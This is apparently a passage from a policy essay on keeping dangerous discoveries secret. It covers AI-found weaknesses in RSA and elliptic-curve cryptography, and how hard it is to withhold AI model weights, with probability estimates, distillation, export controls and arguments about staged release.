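| Systems to replace | Time from December 2026 | Chance of no rediscovery at 10% a year | At 50% a year |
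|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | 7 months | 94% | 67% |
| Key federal systems, key establishment | 4 years | 66% | 6% |
| Key federal systems, signatures | 5 years | 59% | 3% |
| All federal agencies | 9 years | 39% | 0.2% |

On these figures, the secret could plausibly protect a company that moves in 2027, but at the faster rate it would almost certainly fail to protect one that waits for the federal deadlines.

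There is also a limit that no deadline removes. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Let M be the time until a system is replaced, D the time its messages must stay private, and T the time until an adversary has a working attack. Signatures are mostly safe if T is longer than M, because forging a signature that nobody accepts any more is pointless. But an adversary can record a message on the last day before the switch, so messages are safe only if

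T > M + D

If medical records must stay private for 20 years and the system holding them switches encryption in seven months, the weakness would have to stay secret for more than 20 years. At a 10 per cent annual rate of rediscovery, the chance of that is about 11 per cent. A planned end date therefore makes secrecy much easier for signatures than for private messages. For messages, switching early helps mostly by reducing how much an adversary can record.

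### Whether to pause the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, distinguishes withholding a discovery from slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published on 4 December, supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because confidence in a cryptographic system depends on it surviving determined attacks. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories.

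Goldwasser's essay discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in continued confidence in cryptography. Her argument does not depend on that interest, and others without it have reached similar conclusions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published on 7 December, gives historical reasons for not leaving such work to the government. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption chip that would have given officials access to communications, and an outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it. In 2013 leaked documents showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a standard for generating keys in order to weaken it. Because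 the NSA also breaks codes, it is an awkward choice to review every new weakness first.

There are still reasonable arguments for the pause. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and pausing it means there are no further results to steal. If the shortcut still takes too much computation to use, further research would reduce the amount needed. Defenders also need that research less than usual, because they can replace the old methods without knowing precisely how weak they are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that encryption was something of a special case and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

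The disagreement depends largely on how a foreign laboratory would get the result. A pause helps if the laboratory would have to steal the result, but only gives up time if it would find the result on its own. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to code-breaking, and Chinese laboratories were working on it, two months would be about two-thirds of the lead.

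The answer may also differ between old and new encryption methods. More work on breaking RSA mostly helps attackers, since defenders already know they should stop using it, but studying lattices further could help defenders a great deal, because much of the world is about to depend on them and it is far better to find a flaw before the move. None of the accounts of the NSA's request mentions this distinction. A pause limited to the old methods would avoid much of the harm that Goldwasser fears.

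### How this secret could end

As of 7 December nobody had published the methods. At least Anthropic and OpenAI could release them, but there is no sign of a defection. Each company has already claimed credit for the discovery, so it would gain little by publishing, and doing so would endanger its own customers.

A leak is more likely, because people outside the two companies know about the findings. The NSA briefed its British counterparts, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on 2 December that his company had been "briefed on something". These people may not all know the methods. Somebody who had an early draft of Merkle's paper leaked it in 1989, and newspapers reported that the new findings existed before the companies confirmed it. Neither company has said how many people know enough to reproduce them.

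Independent discovery is the greatest danger. Two groups have already found the weaknesses independently, and a third would not need exceptional mathematicians if it had a comparable model and enough computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI say that "American labs are not the only research labs". If the models behind the findings existed by August, and open-weight models catch up in mathematics as quickly as in cyber tasks, where the UK's AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, similar models could be public between December 2026 and March 2027. This estimate is probably too early, since AISI counted from a closed model's release and these models were unreleased. But it suggests that others may be able to look for the weaknesses before the companies finish replacing their own systems, and years before the federal deadlines.

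The announcements will have helped anyone looking for the weaknesses. Flerov had to infer from the absence of fission papers in journals that there was something to find, but the two companies said so outright. They also revealed that AI models found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. The companies presumably withheld their exact timelines because those would show how capable a model the search requires. But defenders could hardly hurry without a warning, and by 6 December Google and Mozilla had already sped up their moves to post-quantum cryptography.

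A holdout might never reveal itself. Another laboratory that found the weaknesses could publish them for the credit, but a foreign intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep quiet and use them. Nobody outside that service would then know that the lead time had run out. Because the weaknesses have always existed, a service may even have found them before either company did.

The best outcome would be for the two companies to decide together to publish the findings once few important systems still use the old methods. Both have announced dates for replacing their own systems, but neither has said whether or when it will release the findings.

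## How model weights differ from scientific papers

Anthropic and OpenAI could write up the cryptographic weaknesses as a paper, so they are withholding much the same kind of thing as physicists did in 1940. Model weights are less like the earlier secrets, in some ways that make them easier to withhold and others that make them harder.

### Who can build a rival model, and at what cost

Two groups had detected fission neutrons by March 1939, and two groups made H5N1 viruses that spread through the air. More developers than that can build a leading AI model, which makes withholding the weights harder. In March 2026, according to the United Nations University, six developers (Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) were within 25 points of one another on the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A 25-point lead means people prefer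 the leader's answer only about 54 per cent of the time. But fewer developers are closely matched on any one dangerous skill. The big jumps in cyber ability that AISI recorded in April came from two companies.

The cost of training makes model weights easier to withhold than scientific findings. Szilard needed $2,000 to rent the radium for his experiment. The most expensive AI training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates.

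A company that follows the leaders may pay much less than they did. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of their research computing budgets three companies spent on the final training runs of the models they released:

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
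| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 10% | $500 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 23% | $32 million |

Most of the money went on work other than final training runs, such as generating training data and running experiments to find out which methods work. A rival that already knows which methods work could skip many of those experiments. If followers save money this way, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The figures are also too old to include GLM-5.3, which probably cost more than Z.ai's earlier models.

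Choosing training data carefully can reduce the cost further. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI, reports that a model called OLMo 3.1 Think matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights. High costs therefore keep amateurs out for a long time but may delay a well-funded company by only a few months.

### A finished tool, and what its announcement gives away

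Model weights are easier to withhold than a scientific fact because an AI company can demonstrate its model, sell access to it and let outsiders test it without giving anyone a copy. A physicist in 1939 could not prove that fission released neutrons without revealing that fact.

Failing to withhold model weights also has worse consequences than failing to withhold a paper, because anyone who obtains a finished model needs only suitable hardware to use it. Even that requirement is becoming easier to meet. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. People who can't afford to run today's strongest open model will probably be able to afford an equally capable one before long.

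Announcing a model, as happened with Mythos Preview, helps rivals even when the weights stay private, because they learn what is possible. With fission, that knowledge was a large part of the secret. With an AI model, a rival still has to do the expensive work, so an announcement makes withholding harder but reveals less than it would have with fission.

Published methods give away more than published weights. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) uses a simple model in which building an advanced AI requires several key ideas. Suppose it requires five, and a small team has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one within a year. The team then has about a 3 per cent chance of finding all five alone in that year, but a 50 per cent chance if other groups publish four of them. A company that withholds its weights but publishes its methods is therefore protecting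 less than it may seem.

### Copying a model through its answers

When a company sells access to a model, a rival can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Papers have no real equivalent, since nobody can reconstruct an unpublished paper by asking its author harmless questions. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models in this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, though not level with them.

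Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping unauthorised distillation. According to Quartz, those who accuse DeepSeek and others of it have yet to release evidence of how much recent Chinese progress came from distillation and how much from independent work. Some developers use other companies' models openly. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, trained its first model, Inkling, partly on data from existing open models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5. Each open release can therefore make the next model cheaper to build.

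Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes withholding harder. Companies that sell access can afford to keep their weights private because customers pay them, but some of those customers may be rivals collecting answers. Restricting a model to vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces this risk but gives up most of the income.

Leaks should be easier to prevent with weights than with papers, since customers and most testers never need a copy. But theft is a greater danger, because the stolen file works as it is. Amodei quotes Vice President Vance's 2025 statement that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI", but this general accusation is not evidence that anyone has taken a leading model's weights. A government that did steal them would probably keep them to itself, so the developer would lose its lead over that government but not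 over the public.

### Who can block a release

Breit's committee worked because American physicists published in a few journals, which agreed to consult it. The nearest equivalents to those journals today are the sites that host model files. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* describes how Z.ai released an earlier model on the site under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and share the files.

Withholding model weights is harder than withholding papers because a hosting site has much less power than a journal editor. Physicists needed a respected journal to give them credit, but a well-known AI developer gets attention wherever it puts its files. If one site refuses them, the developer can use another site or its own servers. The hosting site Hugging Face is also unlikely to refuse. In the summer of 2026 it joined Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred others in an open letter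 supporting open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

Governments can control access to models, but mainly to those that stay on a company's servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

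Suppliers of computing power can act earlier, much as the NIH could discourage risky biology by refusing to fund it. Amodei wants the United States to keep powerful chips out of China partly for this reason. But chip controls are compulsory, and they provoke the governments whose companies would have to join any voluntary agreement.

### What a developer gains by releasing

A scientist who withheld a result gave up priority, and the structural biology races suggest that scientists who narrowly came second received about a fifth fewer citations. AI companies can lose much more. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Z.ai's shares had risen by more than 1,100 per cent and that its market value had at times exceeded $127 billion, though it had earned $106 million the year before. Z.ai's shares fell by 40 per cent in two days when its rival Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

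Investors seem to have rewarded strong models rather than open weights, since the shares fell before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. But openness does attract customers. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that American businesses liked open models because they were cheaper and gave them more control. In one payment company's records, about 6 per cent of the businesses that bought AI were paying for platforms that offer such models.

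AI companies' biggest advantage over scientists is that they can earn money without publishing. A physicist earned nothing from an unpublished paper, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models whose weights they keep private. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI companies, most of which release weights, together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as those two. Differences in quality, prices and markets explain some of that gap.

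Publishing weights also lets competitors undercut the developer. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, by the Chinese journalist 张, gives the example of GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies compete to run the same models. Z.ai released the weights on 26 August, and within a day 12 other companies were offering the model. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's use had fallen from 88 to 22 per cent. Total use rose by 17 per cent, but the amount Z.ai handled fell by 70 per cent.

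These losses make withholding easier, and a developer that builds a large business may come to prefer it. But developers are looking for ways to profit from release. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to make a commercial agreement with it, and Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30 per cent of the big cloud companies' income from the model. If courts enforce such terms, publishing will cost developers less, but 张 notes that it is legally unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights.

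Commercial secrecy also has little to do with danger. A company that withholds all its weights for profit will withhold the dangerous ones too, but a change in its business could make releasing them more profitable.

### How delay shrinks as developers catch up

The formula for the unilateralist's curse covered parties that misjudge a release. A simpler version covers every motive. Suppose n developers can each release a dangerous model, and each independently withholds it with probability q. The chance that all of them withhold is

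P(all withhold) = qⁿ

If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of withholding its weights (q = 0.9), the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent with three developers and 35 per cent with ten. Because the number of developers, n, changes over time, the table starts with three capable developers and adds one each month. Each developer decides once, when it becomes capable, and does not change its decision.

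| Months after the start | Capable developers | All withhold (q = 0.9) | All withhold (q = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 48% | 93% |
| 7 | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 12 | 15 | 21% | 86% |
| 24 | 27 | 6% | 76% |

If the first three developers all withhold, the average further wait for a release is

average wait = 1 / (λ × (1 − q))

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the number of new developers each month. With one a month and q = 0.9, the wait is ten months. It doubles to 20 months if q rises to 0.95, or if newcomers arrive only every other month. Withholding can therefore buy useful time, but for any q below 1 the chance that everyone holds keeps falling towards zero as long as new developers keep arriving.

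The numbers are invented, and even well-informed people find the real pace hard to predict. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than four months later.

The weakest assumption is that developers act independently. They watch one another, face the same investors and may have to obey the same government. Like the shared errors described earlier, these influences make each extra developer matter less. They can also favour release. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, once kept its models closed but has since released the weights of some leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. By then, DeepSeek and Alibaba were already giving theirs away.

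Using the same q for everyone is also misleading. Suppose nine developers each withhold with probability 0.99 and a tenth, whose business depends on openness, with probability 0.1. The average is still about 0.9, but the chance that all ten withhold is 9 per cent instead of 35 per cent. Making the nine cautious developers perfectly reliable would raise it only to 10 per cent, whereas persuading the tenth to withhold half the time would raise it to 46 per cent. The actual situation is similar, since several American companies rarely release their best weights and several Chinese ones usually do. How long a delay lasts then depends mostly on how soon a developer committed to openness catches up and how long it is willing to wait before releasing its weights.

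### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

A delay is worth having only if release would do more harm than good. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out how to judge this. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They also ask whether the knowledge leads to a good defence and how quickly people can put it in place.

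Computer security experts have long argued about whether to publish software flaws. Publication often helps defenders more than attackers, because a developer who knows about a flaw can usually write a fix and send it to millions of machines. Biology is different because a new vaccine can take years to develop and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume that the lesson from software applies to them. For example, people's tendency to believe a convincing fake has no simple fix.

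They also recognise that released weights most help people who could not afford to train a model. They advise researchers to judge a rule for the whole field rather than one paper at a time, because an author can nearly always say that one more publication makes little difference, but the combined effect of many may be large. Fouchier, Evans and the students who copied GPT-2 all defended publication partly by arguing that skilled people could do the work anyway.

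On this reasoning, the fission results were a good candidate for secrecy, since publishing them could not have helped anyone defend a city against an atomic bomb. The H5N1 papers were harder to judge, because the data might have helped vaccine developers as well as attackers. Models that find software flaws should be among the best cases for openness, though the Firefox results show that an exploit can be ready before the fix. Amodei makes a similar distinction when he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while the defence would take years.

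Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, is more confident about defenders. He argues that they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can use AI to check it before release. He adds that defenders have a strong reason to adopt new tools because they are already losing, while skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. Attackers can also turn to open models, so restricting closed models mainly handicaps defenders. He wants companies to offer the best closed models widely, with monitoring, and American laboratories to release stronger open models.

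Saxe bases the second recommendation mainly on a different fear, that companies in democracies will come to run most of their AI on Chinese models, which would then execute commands on important servers. He accepts that stronger American open models would also help attackers, but considers this the smaller risk. He thinks that stopping the spread of these abilities would require a level of cooperation that the United States and China have failed to reach on Taiwan, Iran and climate change.

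Saxe's own list of what defenders should fix gives some reason to doubt his confidence in them. It includes outdated software with known flaws and accounts without a second login check, which are old problems with known solutions. If organisations have neglected these for years, many may also be slow to use AI for defence.

The fission cases offer Saxe some support, since secrecy held only once it no longer needed agreement across several countries. But his argument is mostly about stopping the spread of abilities, and delaying it takes less cooperation. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks without any treaty. Amodei is also more hopeful about agreement on preventing AI-made biological weapons, where he thinks China might cooperate out of self-interest.

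### Keeping the option to wait

Bostrom worries most about losing control of an AI more capable than people. Suppose the leading developer needs six months of extra work to make such a system safe. If everyone shares code and methods, its rivals will be close behind, and a six-month delay may give the lead to a less careful developer. He expects that in a large enough group of rivals, at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower, because a developer with a small lead could lose it by making its system safe.

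He also sees advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to control advanced AI, and it lets outsiders look for safety problems, which developers can overlook more easily than performance failures. He therefore considers each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety methods and goals seems good to him, while sharing code and scientific methods could make the race more dangerous. Openness about abilities is harder to judge because it would help society prepare but, in a simple model he cites, makes the race worse.

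Joliot-Curie's refusal fits Bostrom's expectation that some group will go ahead. The recombinant DNA moratorium does not, but the biologists gave up only a few months of work and were protecting themselves. A company that paused near the end of an AI race might give up far more.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes a form of staged release in which a developer always chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. The developer might begin with monitored access through its own servers, then let customers adapt the model there, and later publish the weights. At each step, it should ask whether the model is safe and whether defenders are ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends releasing models in tiers instead of treating openness as a goal in itself.

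Before releasing its Inkling models, the company tested them internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the models to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

That comparison could weaken the standard over time. Each dangerous open release makes the next one look less significant, so the least cautious developer can set the limit for everyone. After GLM-5.3, a model could be nearly as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview and still add little to what was already public. Thinking Machines partly anticipates this problem. It says the comparison is not sufficient and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

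The botulinum case suggests that waiting can produce better evidence, but that laboratory had no rivals to hurry it. GPT-2 is a closer match for Thinking Machines' plan, and a full-size copy appeared before OpenAI had finished its staged release. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful. A developer following this plan would therefore have to set its pace partly by its rivals' progress, even if its own tests were not finished.
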